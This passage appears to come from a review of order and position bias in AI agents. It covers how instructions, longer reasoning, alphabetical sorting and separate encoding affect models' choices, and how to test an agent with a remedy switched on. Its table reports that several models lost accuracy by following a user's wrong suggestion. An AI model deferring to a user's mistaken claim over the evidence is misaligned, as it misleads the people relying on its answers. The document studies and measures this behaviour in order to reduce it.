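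Instructions are easier to apply but less reliable. Telling shopping models to ignore position reduced their bias but did not remove it. Xiao and Yu tried two more specific instructions on agents whose user had suggested a wrong answer. The first was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen, and the second was to search for evidence against its leading answer. The table gives the results in percentage points of accuracy.

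| Model | Lost to the suggestion | Change, reading both sides | Change, seeking contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +16.5 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +21.0 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +1.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −12.5 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +11.2 | +30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Instructing the models to seek contrary evidence helped four of the six, but it made MiniMax M2.5 less accurate, even though the share of trials in which MiniMax opened documents supporting the right answer rose by 7 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30 points though it opened such documents hardly more often, so the instruction must have changed how it used evidence it was already reading.

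These trials were exploratory, and the user's suggestion was always wrong. An instruction to look for evidence against the leading answer could do harm when that answer is right. Xiao and Yu also did not test whether the instructions reduce the effect of search-result order. If they do, they would probably help Claude Opus 5 more than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Opus 5 often left the better document unopened and Sol nearly always opened it.

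### Whether longer reasoning helps

Several studies suggest that letting an agent reason for longer reduces order effects. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy depended less on the position of the right answer when its built-in reasoning was on. Wadi and Ma's shopping agents showed less position bias at higher levels of reasoning effort. A simple prompt to think step by step was less dependable in Li and colleagues' tests, where it narrowed the accuracy gap between positions for most models but widened DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 points to 3.4.

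By contrast, *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that within each reasoning model, position bias on a question grew with the length of the reasoning. According to a summary by the website NeuronFeed, the correlation was positive in 12 of 13 set-ups, ranging from 0.11 to 0.41 after controlling for accuracy. The full DeepSeek-R1 model had a bias score of 0.019 overall, but 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the longest reasoning.

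A correlation across questions does not show that reasoning causes bias, because models reason longest about hard questions, where order also matters most. In the additive model, suppose long reasoning halves the bonus for first place from 1 to 0.5 on a question where two options are tied. Swapping the options still changes each one's probability of being chosen by 24 percentage points. On an easy question, where the quality gap is 3 and reasoning is brief, so the bonus stays at 1, the swap changes it by only 10 points. Longer reasoning goes with a larger order effect across these two questions, even though it halved the bonus.

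Other studies show that a model's first guess can affect how long it reasons. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models reason longer when their reasoning conflicts with their first guess. In its character-counting task, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 32% more tokens in the half of cases where the conflict was greater. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied estimates that models' own values seemed to bias, and found that longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models. But the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side they disfavoured, so the paper warns against concluding that the extra reasoning prevented bias.

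*More Thinking, More Bias* provides stronger evidence by interrupting models' reasoning and having them resume from different points. NeuronFeed reports that, for a seven-billion-parameter model, the share of continuations that shifted to the option in the favoured position rose from 16% at early points to 32% at late ones. This is good evidence that reasoning itself can add bias if the early and late points come from the same chains of reasoning. If they don't, the late points will come mostly from hard questions, which have the longest chains, and the difficulty of those questions could explain the rise.

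Reasoning may reduce or increase bias, depending on the choice. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) examined demographic bias by giving models pairs of matching cases. As a model reasoned, it became more confident in the answer it already favored in each case. The bias disappeared when the model initially favored the same answer in both cases, and grew when it favored opposite answers.

The additive model shows how this could work for position. Suppose first place adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a choice, and reasoning then multiplies the total by four. If Rosa's is better than Luna by 2 in log-odds, the agent initially picks Rosa's 92% of the time when it is listed first and 82% when it is second. After reasoning, it picks Rosa's almost every time in either order, so the order effect nearly disappears. If the restaurants are tied, the agent initially picks Rosa's 62% of the time when it is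 listed first and 38% when it is second. Reasoning changes those rates to 88% and 12%, which triples the order effect.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fits this account. It tested four small models on economic choices and found that explaining their reasoning before choosing generally made their choices more deterministic. The estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and also grew in two other models. In Qwen3 8B it changed from 0.31 to −1.14, so the model favoured the other position. Reasoning reduces bias more reliably on exam questions, perhaps because they have a right answer that reasoning can find.

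The clearest test of whether more reasoning reduces order effects would randomly assign different amounts of reasoning to the same questions, each shown in the same two orders. Paruchuri and colleagues came close by raising Gemini Pro 3.1's reasoning limit. The higher limit made answers less likely to change with the order on hard medical questions but made no difference on easier ones. Kraishan's similar test of other cognitive biases found no reliable reduction, but the test was weak because some models used few of the extra tokens. More reasoning is therefore worth trying for capable models on questions with right answers, but there is little reason to rely on it when options are nearly tied. Unusually long reasoning could still be a sign that the agent should choose again with the list in another order.

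### Stable choices and good choices

The easiest way to make an agent insensitive to the order it receives is to sort the list alphabetically before the model reads it. The platform can then shuffle the restaurants without changing what the model sees. But the position bias now favours the same restaurant every time. Suppose Rosa's is better than Luna by 1 in log-odds and being listed first adds 1. Sorting always puts Luna first, so the agent picks Rosa's 50% of the time, compared with 69% if the order were random.

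More sophisticated remedies can also make a model's answers stable without making them correct. Liu and colleagues tested Jeva 4B, a released decision model that encodes options separately. Its answers never changed with the order of the options, and 64.1% of them were correct. d3-mini, a model of similar size, gave different answers in 5.9% of pairs of orders, but it answered 72.7% of questions correctly in every order tested. A user would therefore be better off with d3-mini, although it is less stable. The two models also differ in their training, so this is not a fair test of separate encoding.

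Many wrong choices have little to do with order. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) found that in 80% of the wrong tool calls it examined, the model gave more attention to the right tool's description than to any other. Moving or repeating that description corrected at most 23% of the errors. Changing the model's internal processing to favour the right tool corrected 59% to 91%, but that requires knowing which tool is right. A version that used the model's own attention to choose the tool raised accuracy by 11.9 points on one test, but according to the paper, it does not yet work for agents that take several turns.

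### Testing the agent with its remedy on

A remedy changes which options the model sees and how the agent decides, so testing the model alone does not show how an agent with the remedy will behave. Testing the remedy alone can also mislead. Blankenstein and colleagues' filter almost never kept an unsuitable tool, but one weather service still got few calls in the complete system, perhaps because the agent had trouble using it. Judged only by the documents MiniMax opened, the instruction to seek contrary evidence would have seemed to work.

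The evaluator should therefore shuffle the list before it reaches the filter or any other added step, and score the agent's final action. Running the same scenarios and orders without the remedy shows what it changed. The comparison should include accuracy, cost and time-outs as well as the flip rate, since a remedy that runs the model 98 times may miss a deadline. If the remedy itself is random, the evaluator must also repeat runs with the same order. An agent that samples evenly among five tools has an 80% flip rate even when the order stays the same, and without repeated runs this would look like a large order effect.
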